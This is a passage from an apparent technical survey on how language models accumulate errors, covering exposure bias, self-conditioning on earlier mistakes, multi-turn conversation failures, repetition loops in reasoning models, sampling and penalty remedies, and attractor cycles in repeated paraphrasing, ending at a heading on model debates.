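The formulas in the previous section don't specify how often a model goes wrong or how often it recovers. Researchers first tried to measure this on small models that continued encyclopedia articles, and they reached opposite conclusions. Since 2025, experiments on tasks with correct answers have been more consistent. They show that many models make more errors once their context contains their own errors, and that some errors persist until something outside the model corrects them.

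### The dispute over exposure bias

If a model's own text harms what it writes next, giving it real text instead should help. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He et al., 2019; final version 2021) tested this with a small transformer trained on half of a large collection of Wikipedia text. The model received 20 words of real text, then 20 to 60 more words, either real or its own, and had to write the next 20. Real prefixes raised the scores of these last 20 words by about 1% at most on several automatic measures, including BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Longer prefixes made little difference to the gain. Human raters gave the continuations of real text only 0.02 to 0.04 points more for quality, on a scale from 0 to 5.

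He et al. also compared next-word probabilities, which required a source of text whose true probabilities were known. They used one trained model as this reference, trained a smaller model on its output, and measured the distance between the two models' predictions. The distance was at most 3% larger when the prefix came from the smaller model than when it came from the reference model. Shuffling the words of the prefix increased the distance by almost 90%.

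Tianxing He and colleagues found that when a language model continued from a shuffled prefix, the damage to its text faded as it wrote more words. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it counteracts exposure bias. They acknowledged that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their tests, so a good score could partly reflect forgetting the prefix.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, using a measure from imitation learning. They compared the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with an expert, which was a GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia. At each token they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which is the expected extra surprise from using GPT-2's probabilities when the expert's are the true ones. Let ε be the average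 divergence on real text. The total over T generated tokens would be Tε if GPT-2's own text did no additional harm, and T²ε in the worst case.

With plain sampling, the accumulated error was 39% higher than Tε. Greedy decoding raised the excess to 61%, and beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and favours the most probable, raised it to 70%. Sampling at temperature 1.2 reduced it to 25%. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so Arora and colleagues described the accumulated error as nearly quadratic. That description makes the effect sound larger than it was, because the worst-case excess for a 500-token text would be 49,900%.

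They also argued that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, doesn't measure how errors accumulate. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise on held-out text. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with ε but only 0.40 with the total divergence per generated token. The near-perfect correlation follows from the definitions, since both quantities are averages over real prefixes and therefore don't reflect what a model does after its own text.

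The two groups drew different conclusions, but their results can be compared because both calculated the ratio of the divergence after the model's own text to the divergence after real text. This ratio was about 1.01 or 1.02 for He and colleagues and 1.39 for Arora and colleagues under plain sampling. Length may explain part of the gap, because He and colleagues used prefixes of at most about 100 words, while Arora and colleagues generated up to 512 tokens. The choice of divergence also matters. He and colleagues used measures with a fixed maximum, but Arora and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no maximum, so a few very poor predictions can dominate the total. Arora and colleagues' highest figures came from greedy decoding and beam search, which often made GPT-2 repeat itself and which He and colleagues did not test.

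Both groups studied small models without post-training, on text with no single correct continuation. Their results concern improbable prefixes much more than erroneous ones. To find out whether mistakes cause more mistakes, researchers needed tasks with checkable answers.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. If the total is 40 and the new word is worth −12, the right reply is 28. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the new total followed from the previous one, so one mistake did not make every later answer wrong.

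The experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same result, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

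This decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with fabricated ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they named *self-conditioning*.

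Larger models handled length better. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but wrong answers in the history still reduced their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model that predicts likely continuations should assign a higher probability to another wrong answer after a list of wrong answers, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

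Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, studied more than 50 models and also found that both length and earlier errors do harm. They used tasks such as matrix multiplication, where every element of a long answer has one correct value, and altered elements at chosen points. The harm from length levelled off as answers grew longer. The effect of errors depended more on the overall accuracy of the answer so far than on the accuracy of the nearest elements.

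Solving a problem reliably on a clean prompt gives a model limited protection against wrong answers earlier in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured models' accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without two such answers. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy on each problem in the two conditions was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on the clean prompt was therefore a poor predictor of which problems it would solve after the wrong answers.

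A failed attempt at the same problem also seems to do more harm than other added text. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small programming models lost 6.1 percentage points when their own failed program was in the context, but lost nothing when the context held two correct solutions to other problems. Models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better when they started over than when they tried to repair their failed program. At 7 billion parameters, the difference disappeared.

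Real agent tasks are harder to analyse, because judging whether a step was wrong is often subjective. Sinha and colleagues looked through annotated records of failed runs for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks in a text-based world.

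### Thinking, checking and trimming the context

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation, or the models may handle each turn more independently because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

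Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step, with their earlier reasoning left in the context, still made more errors after a faulty history. The model family, the training and the contents of the context all differ in this comparison, so it cannot show which of them matters.

Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition. The true error rate may have been higher, since a model can correct itself while it reasons.

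Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify their last total at every turn and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, which is a longer task than the single addition being checked. The checks helped the Gemma3 models at first but used up their context window, and accuracy later collapsed more sharply than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and often failed at the check itself, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes.

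A model that correctly judges a draft to be wrong may still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, and looked only at cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Some of Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered and could even do better than without a draft, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without one.

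Removing the errors from the context worked better. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3 12B's context, the model stayed accurate for longer, and smaller windows helped more than larger ones. Trimming works in the adding task because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new word. An agent that fixes a program may need a requirement from the first message or a test result from 50 steps ago, which a fixed window could delete. Even in the adding task, the model cannot recalculate the true total once the earlier words are gone, so it makes fewer new errors but cannot correct an old one.

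### Conversations that take a wrong turn

A model can go wrong in conversation by answering before it has all the information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. Over more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the complete instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction did not itself cause the drop.

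Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and compared the 90th and 10th percentile scores. In conversation, the 90th percentile score was 16% lower than with complete instructions, and the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but whether they did varied much more from run to run. Setting the temperature to zero made answers to complete instructions much more consistent but barely helped in conversation. An early difference in wording can change the rest of the exchange.

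"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" attributes the drop partly to models proposing complete solutions too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on those solutions when the missing facts arrive. A final message restating everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%. The same information in a single message, with no earlier conversation, gave 91%, so having the earlier exchange in the context lowered the score by roughly 14 points.

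The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ. In the adding task, all the information is available at every turn, and a model can ignore its earlier answers. In these conversations, the reasoning models' replies were a third longer than the other models', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

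In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with more recent models and still found losses, from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B on a 100-point scale. They then replayed the users' messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Replacements as long as the original replies had almost the same average effect, so shortening the context does not explain the change.

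Removing earlier replies helped when the model had to choose software commands but hurt when it had to write code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. In 76 of 157 failed conversations that Li and colleagues selected, replacing a single reply produced a correct answer. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since 17 of the 60 replacements they retested did not have the same effect in all three runs.

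About half the failures remained after all the model's earlier replies were removed, so those replies cannot fully explain them. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability.

### One run, several kinds of error

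A single accuracy score can hide which part of a task is failing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers. Over 20 runs, Serval separately scored how well the model kept count, processed the current record and recognized duplicates.

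The count was correct on all 8,000 lines. Errors in processing the current record stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. The chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of this rise came from harder questions, because repeats after 150 or 300 steps were possible only late in the run. The model also wrongly reported 39 new codes as duplicates in the second half, compared with one in the first.

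Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The count now failed in all 20 runs, while errors in processing the current record did not measurably increase. The count also failed in every run with lists of codes the model had already seen, even though these lists should have been useful.

To see what the count depended on, Serval changed one of the model's answers about 100 steps into an undisturbed run, making the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When each new message began with the correct count so far, all 20 runs returned to the true number within two steps. The model may have been adding one to the last number it saw, which is a reasonable way to follow the instructions, so continuing from the wrong number doesn't necessarily mean it failed to detect a conflict.

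Reminders also counteracted the effect of the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the model lost the true count in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none when a correct reminder came before every record. Neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the true count, and four returned to it but later lost it again. The reminders came from software that already had the answer, and a deployed system may not have such software.

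### Error rates and recovery rates

Most of this evidence concerns e, the error rate in the two-state model. Sinha and colleagues measured how e changes with the share of mistakes in the context, and Amit and colleagues did much the same for long answers. Neither result is an estimate of the recovery rate r. In the adding task, a model that adds correctly to a wrong total is scored as fully correct, whether or not it ever returns to the true total.

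Arora and colleagues' total divergence and Laban and Hayashi's final scores both combine the rate of errors with the rate of recovery, so a poor result cannot be attributed to frequent errors or to slow recovery. Li and colleagues come closer to isolating recovery by showing how often a failed conversation succeeds once the model's replies are removed, but that recovery depends on outside editing.

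He and colleagues followed damaged text over time, as an estimate of r requires, but the recovery they observed was a return to ordinary-looking prose. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) examined unaided recovery from actual mistakes by having a stronger model review Qwen3-8B's work on customer-service and software-tool tasks. The stronger model marked 19.5% of steps as wrong, and by its assessment Qwen3-8B later recovered from 18.7% of those errors. The 18.7% is the share of errors eventually corrected, so it can't be compared directly with a probability per step.

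The difference matters when errors can become irreversible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third state, permanent failure, to the two-state model. If an off-course agent has a 5% chance of failing permanently at each step and a 5% chance of recovering, half of its errors end in permanent failure. Raising the chance of recovering to 45% reduces that share to one in ten.

Serval's ledger provides estimates of both rates, though only for a simple count. With irrelevant text before each record, the model had about a 0.7% chance per step of making its first counting error. At that rate, the two-state formula predicts a wrong count on 67% of the lines over 400 steps if the model never recovers, and on 36% if it recovers at a rate of just 1% per step. Serval observed 63%, so the actual recovery rate was probably far below 1%. When each message supplied the true count, the same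 model returned to it within one or two steps after the planted error.

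## Repetition loops and why they are hard to leave

In a repetition loop, a model repeats the same passage, often until it reaches a length limit. Loops can start without anyone inserting an error, and a simple program can detect them, so they are the clearest example of a bad state that a model enters on its own and seldom leaves.

### Early findings

Researchers first studied loops as part of *text degeneration*, in which a good language model produces bland, incoherent or repetitive text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the model mentioned a study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Plain sampling avoided the loop but produced nonsense, because each improbable token was rarely picked but there were thousands of them, so one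 came up too often. They proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9.

A phrase tends to become more probable each time it recurs in the prefix, even if its words are random. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by repeating single sentences up to 100 times. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they were the first time, and the probabilities kept rising until they reached a ceiling. People rarely repeat a sentence immediately, and the rate was about 0.02% in the Wikipedia text the model was trained on. But names and set phrases do recur, so predicting whatever followed the same words earlier often works. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that models repeated themselves much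 less if training kept them from attending to repeated words.

Chiang and Chen asked whether exposure bias leads to loops. They had GPT-2 continue the first 50 tokens of web texts, and about 93% of the greedy continuations ended in a loop, compared with under 1% of the sampled ones. If exposure bias is responsible, something should go wrong before the loop starts. They compared 50 pairs of real and generated passages, cut off before the loop, and picked out the generated one 78% of the time. GPT-2's hidden states also started to have fewer neighbours from real text about ten tokens before the repetition began. This shows that odd text tends to precede loops but not that it causes them, and Chiang and Chen concluded only that exposure bias is probably part of the cause.

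### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, whose long chains of thought contain many checks and restarts. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. A looser rule of ten tokens appearing ten times would have raised QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the solution kept using.

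All nine models looped at temperature zero. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on text written by QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. It looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones. Two Phi-4 models from Microsoft were an exception and looped more on easy problems, because they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it.

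The student loops more often than its teacher, which Pipis and colleagues take as evidence that loops come from imperfect learning. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution exactly would loop no more often than the teacher.

Pipis and colleagues also tested both models on the same prefixes. In one problem, the student had to find the probability that a certain letter appears in the last of six alphabetically sorted two-letter words. It ended up endlessly restating that each word consists of its two letters in order. They cut the text just before this final loop and had each model continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time, while the teacher never looped and made substantial progress, though not all of its continuations reached the right answer.

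On a second problem, the student made a mistake, derived a contradiction from it, noted the contradiction, and started again with the same mistake. It did this several times, so it could report that something was wrong long before it recovered. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake in all five continuations. The student eventually got past the contradiction but then fell into another loop, listing the same sums without end. When the teacher took over there, it also looped in all five continuations. By then the prefix contained many rounds of repeated reasoning, which suggests that a bad enough prefix can trap even a model that would rarely have written it. Three prefixes from one student are too few to show how often this happens.

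### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle called a star graph to study how imperfect learning could produce loops rather than ordinary mistakes. A start point leads to a junction where n paths branch off, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model trains on example walks that, at each step, either move one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 or jump back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump represents the restatements and restarts in a chain of thought.

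The only hard decision is at the junction. The labels change in every puzzle, so the model would have to trace the right path back from the goal, and transformers fail to learn this when the paths are long. Everywhere else there is just one way forward, and jumping back is always easy.

Suppose a model can't tell the n paths apart. To do well in training, it has to match how often each move occurs on average. The jump follows in 30% of cases, whatever the puzzle. Each path is the right one in only one puzzle out of n, so it follows in a share 0.7/n of cases. Formally, the model's average surprise at the junction is

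−0.3 ln q₀ − (0.7/n)(ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)

where q₀ is the probability it gives to the jump and q₁ to qₙ are the probabilities it gives to the paths. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the minimum is at q₀ = 0.3 and qᵢ = 0.7/n.

Suppose a model at a junction gives a total probability of 0.7 to moving forward, split evenly among paths it can't distinguish, and 0.3 to jumping back to the start. With two paths, each gets 0.35, so greedy decoding picks one of them. With three, each gets only about 0.23, so greedy decoding picks the jump, and the model goes back and forth between the start and the junction forever. Pipis and colleagues call this *risk aversion*, though the calculation involves no attitude to risk.

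This argument assumes a model that uses only its current position. A transformer's input includes the whole walk, so it might learn to break the cycle. To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained one with 85 million parameters. With five long paths and greedy decoding, it mostly bounced between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, while choosing a path at random would succeed in 20%. With five short paths, which this model could learn to tell apart, it didn't loop at all. In a similar test with short paths, a two-layer network jumped back from the junction about ten times per puzzle, while the full network never did. This fits the finding that small models loop more.

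### Returning to the same mistake

Loops can also start when no step is hard. In another version of the puzzle, each example walk takes one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if it was wrong. The correct probability at the junction is 0.2 for each path, and the trained model's estimates were off by about 0.05. The same path ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding often repeated it, and the model solved only 44% of the puzzles. If the errors had changed at every visit, greedy decoding would have tried different paths and soon reached the goal.

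Some of the model's preference for the same path must come from persistent errors in what it learned, which Pipis and colleagues call *temporally correlated errors*. Taking a path once could also make the model more likely to take it again, as in the self-conditioning experiments described earlier. To separate the two explanations, they looked at the path that ranked second. Greedy decoding doesn't take that path, so the model can't be copying its own choice. Even so, the same path ranked second on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with about 20% if the rankings were independent.

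A small change to the example walks removed these loops. The probability of each path already visited fell by 0.1, which went to the unvisited paths. After one visit, the visited path had a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.225, so errors of 0.05 can't make the visited path the most likely choice. A model trained on these walks solved every puzzle with greedy decoding and never took the same path twice.

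The two mechanisms can also combine. In a version with ten paths, the example walks took the right path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. Suppose the model can't distinguish the paths at first. After it tries one of those wrong paths and comes back, it can recognise that path, and the best estimate of the path's probability is 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so greedy decoding picks the same wrong path again. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why the trained model looped heavily and solved only 15% of these puzzles. The looping also resembles the behaviour of the student that kept returning to its contradiction.

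### Why confidence grows

In the two real chains of thought, the probability of the most likely token rose towards 1 as the final loop went on. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first puzzle by replacing one in every 1,000 example walks with one that went back and forth between the start and the junction. These few examples hardly changed the model's predictions early in a walk, but after several rounds of a loop, the probability of jumping back climbed from about 0.3 towards 1 in most cases. Without these examples, it stayed roughly constant.

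Bayes' rule gives the same result. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the junction and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping walk always does. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping one by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The odds start at about 1 to 1,000 and rise to roughly 2.5 to 1 after five round trips and 6,000 to 1 after ten. The model's growing confidence that it is continuing a looping walk is justified, but it doesn't help the model reach the goal.

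In a version of the puzzle at temperature 0.2, the average number of jumps from the junction was 34 with the added examples and 6 without them. Pipis and colleagues call this effect a catalyst because it strengthens loops that begin for other reasons. They suggest that pretraining data could have the same effect on language models, since some documents in it repeat the same text many times.

### When a loop becomes absorbing

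An absorbing state is one that a random process never leaves once it has entered. In the recovery model described earlier, it has a recovery rate of zero. Recovery rates are usually hard to measure, but for an exact loop researchers can calculate them, because they know in advance what the prefix will be for as long as the loop lasts. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, use this fact. Let Qⱼ be the probability that the model completes another copy of the passage when the prefix already contains j copies. Starting from k copies, the probability that the loop lasts for at least m more is

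Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

If the repeated passage has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, another copy follows with probability 0.90, and the loop lasts about 9.5 more copies on average. If each token has a probability of 0.9999, the loop lasts about 1,000 more copies on average, or 10,000 tokens.

Under plain sampling, the model can leave either loop, because other tokens always keep some probability. Top-p sampling can remove this way out. With a threshold of 0.9, any token whose probability is at least 0.9 fills the permitted set by itself, so the model always samples it. If this happens at every position in the repeated passage, the loop can't end. Top-p sampling still makes loops less likely to start than greedy decoding does, and Holtzman and colleagues introduced it partly to avoid repetition.

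Chen and Wang gave 11 open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, prefixes that repeated one of 150 passages up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under plain sampling.

In practice, a loop with a tiny chance of ending is almost as bad as one that cannot end. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B write structured text, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 of 360 outputs looped until the limit. At the same temperature but with no truncation of the token distribution, so that leaving the loop was always possible, 53 did.

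### Temperature and repetition penalties

The star graph shows what raising the temperature can and can't do. The simple model from earlier can't distinguish between five paths, so it gives 0.3 to the jump and 0.14 to each path.

| Temperature | Probability of jumping back | Probability of the right path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
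| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

A higher temperature gets the model past the junction more often, but it never makes the right path more probable than a wrong one. In a version of the puzzle where the example walks sometimes tried wrong paths, Pipis and colleagues' trained transformer took an average of 67.4 steps at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and solved about 72% of the puzzles within the token limit. In the puzzle with correlated errors, where the model's estimates were almost right, it took 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for a perfect learner. Raising the temperature therefore works well only when the model's errors are small.

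The real models followed a similar pattern. Loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the students still wrote longer answers than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default truncation settings, so these results don't separate the effect of temperature from that of top-p.

Newer work suggests that randomness helps some reasoning models mainly because it prevents loops. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes how to find the token where a loop begins and train the model to prefer plausible alternatives at that point. This training reduced Qwen3.5-4B's looping rate under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%. The trained model scored best at temperatures close to zero and got worse as the temperature approached 1. One round of training was not always enough, because other tokens could then start loops.

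Repetition penalties make tokens that have already appeared less probable. A fixed penalty of 1, on the scale that most software uses, divides a token's odds relative to unused tokens by about 2.7. A loop's next token that was favored by 1,000 to 1 is therefore still favored by about 370 to 1. In ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models, a fixed penalty of this size left at least 77% of passages locked in a loop. A penalty that grew with every use of a token left none locked by the end.

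Penalties can also fail because of exceptions that protect formatting. DRY, a popular method evaluated in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), increases the penalty exponentially with the length of the repeated text, but it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that survived DRY, and in all of them, no stretch between such marks was longer than seven tokens. When they added a penalty based on how often the same continuation had occurred, the number of outputs that looped until the length limit fell from 150 to 0 out of 1,800.

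Good text also repeats itself, so repetition penalties can make it worse. The DRY penalty lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since derivations often reuse the same expressions. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty of another type made a small model write code with increasingly broken syntax until it reached the length limit in 22 of 30 outputs for one programming prompt.

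A model that escapes a loop may still fail to complete its task. Chen and Wang's combined penalty eliminated all the loops that ran to the limit in Qwen3-4B's structured output, but the share of outputs with at least 90% of the requested items rose only from 15% to 20%.

*DeLoop* (2026) found something similar in agents that repeat an action. After training, Qwen3-8B gave a known way out a higher probability than the repeated action in 69.2% of cases, up from 49.6%. But it still took that way out in about a fifth of cases, no more often than before, and it declared the task finished much more often.

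### Larger and more recent models

The star graph experiment shows that these mechanisms can cause loops, but not that they cause loops in any deployed chatbot. The puzzle model has 85 million parameters and was trained only on puzzles. Each of its actions is a single token, and the experimenter knows which one is right. In a real chain of thought, the same step can be worded in many ways, and several mechanisms may act at once. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also had to retrain the puzzle models after a reader found a technical error. Retraining changed some results but not the main conclusions.

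*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) included larger commercial models in its tests. It used 700 new problems that tend to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to many digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, looped on about 5% of these problems with thinking turned on and 7% without. Neither looped on AIME problems. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters looped on 62% of the 700 problems.

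Duan and colleagues report no significant relation between a model's size and how often it loops, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. However, the rate Duan and colleagues measured did fall with size in the distilled Qwen family, which both groups tested, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. Among Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, it stayed between 27% and 31%. Size may matter less in models that already learn their training data fairly well.

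Duan and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could distinguish looping text from ordinary reasoning with about 99% accuracy using a model's hidden states. A warning system based on this classifier detected 64% to 76% of loops of one type before they began, usually about 40 sentences or more in advance, but raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal runs. The models therefore kept looping even though their activations contained a usable signal of the loop.

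Loops still occurred in late 2026. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in two of ten attempts at a long task in Chinese. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models, with up to 375 billion parameters, that went through an added training stage specifically to prevent loops.

The effect of reinforcement learning on looping seems to vary. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that a small model's looping rate fell from 15.7% to 0.36% over its later training stages, the last of which was reinforcement learning. Pipis and colleagues found almost no difference between two Phi-4 models, one of which had received a small amount of reinforcement learning. They suggest that reinforcement learning can leave the same weakness because it resembles training a model on its own best attempts, and the model may be unable to learn everything that made those attempts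 succeed.

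## Stable patterns in long model conversations, and what it takes to move them

A conversation can settle into a pattern without repeating any text. For example, two copies of a model may keep writing new sentences while their tone and subject hardly change. Each sentence may be about as surprising as ordinary prose, unlike the text of a repetition loop, and the pattern shows only when someone compares many messages. Researchers describe such patterns in terms from dynamical systems, and some have begun to measure how much it takes to move a model out of one.

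### Attractors, basins and escape

A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule that turns each state into the next. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" turns 10 into 6, then 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2. If someone changes the number to 7 along the way, the sequence still approaches 2. The number 2 is an *attractor*, a state that the system approaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. An attractor can also be a cycle of several states. Its *basin* is the set of states that lead to it, which in this example includes every number. Other systems have several attractors, and an *escape* is a disturbance that carries the system out of its current basin.

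Only part of this carries over to generated text. Texts have no obvious distance between them, so researchers usually use an embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They may then cluster nearby texts, and the border of a basin depends on how they do this. Because sampling is random, the same prefix can lead to different endings, so it belongs to a basin only with some probability. If every new message joins the context, the prefix keeps growing and never recurs, though a feature of the recent text, such as its tone, can recur. Two conversations with the same tone may have different histories and react differently to the same disturbance.

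The idea is still testable. It predicts that conversations with different openings should become more alike in some respect, and that they should return to the pattern after a small disturbance. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured how strong the first effect, which they call attraction, is. They passed texts along chains of 50 model calls and fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the last text, such as its toxicity, from the same property of the first. A flat line means that the starting text made no difference, so attraction is as strong as possible. Attraction was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

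### Paraphrasing in circles

Repeated paraphrasing comes closest to the textbook case, because the model sees only the latest version and the context does not grow. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The versions began to alternate between two forms instead of drifting ever further from the original. In one example, GPT-4o mini called the filibuster in the US Senate a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

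To measure this, they compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. The distance d between two texts is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other, adjusted for length, and the score is

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A high τ does not prove a cycle, because a text that stopped changing would score 1. The better evidence is that odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did even-numbered ones, while neighbouring versions differed more.

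The cycle arises because going back is usually an acceptable answer, since if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is usually a good paraphrase of B. Over the rounds, the models became more confident in their predictions of the next version, and the previous version became easier to predict from the current one.

Wang and colleagues then tried to break the cycle. Switching at random between four prompts or between four models did not stop it. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the cycle persisted until the text turned into nonsense. They also altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The cycle was stable partly because the procedure drew ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one. Picking one of the ten at random weakened the cycle.

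They also gave the model the previous version and asked for a paraphrase that differed from both texts, which produced a three-step cycle. The length of the cycle therefore depends on how much earlier text the model is given.

### Debates between models

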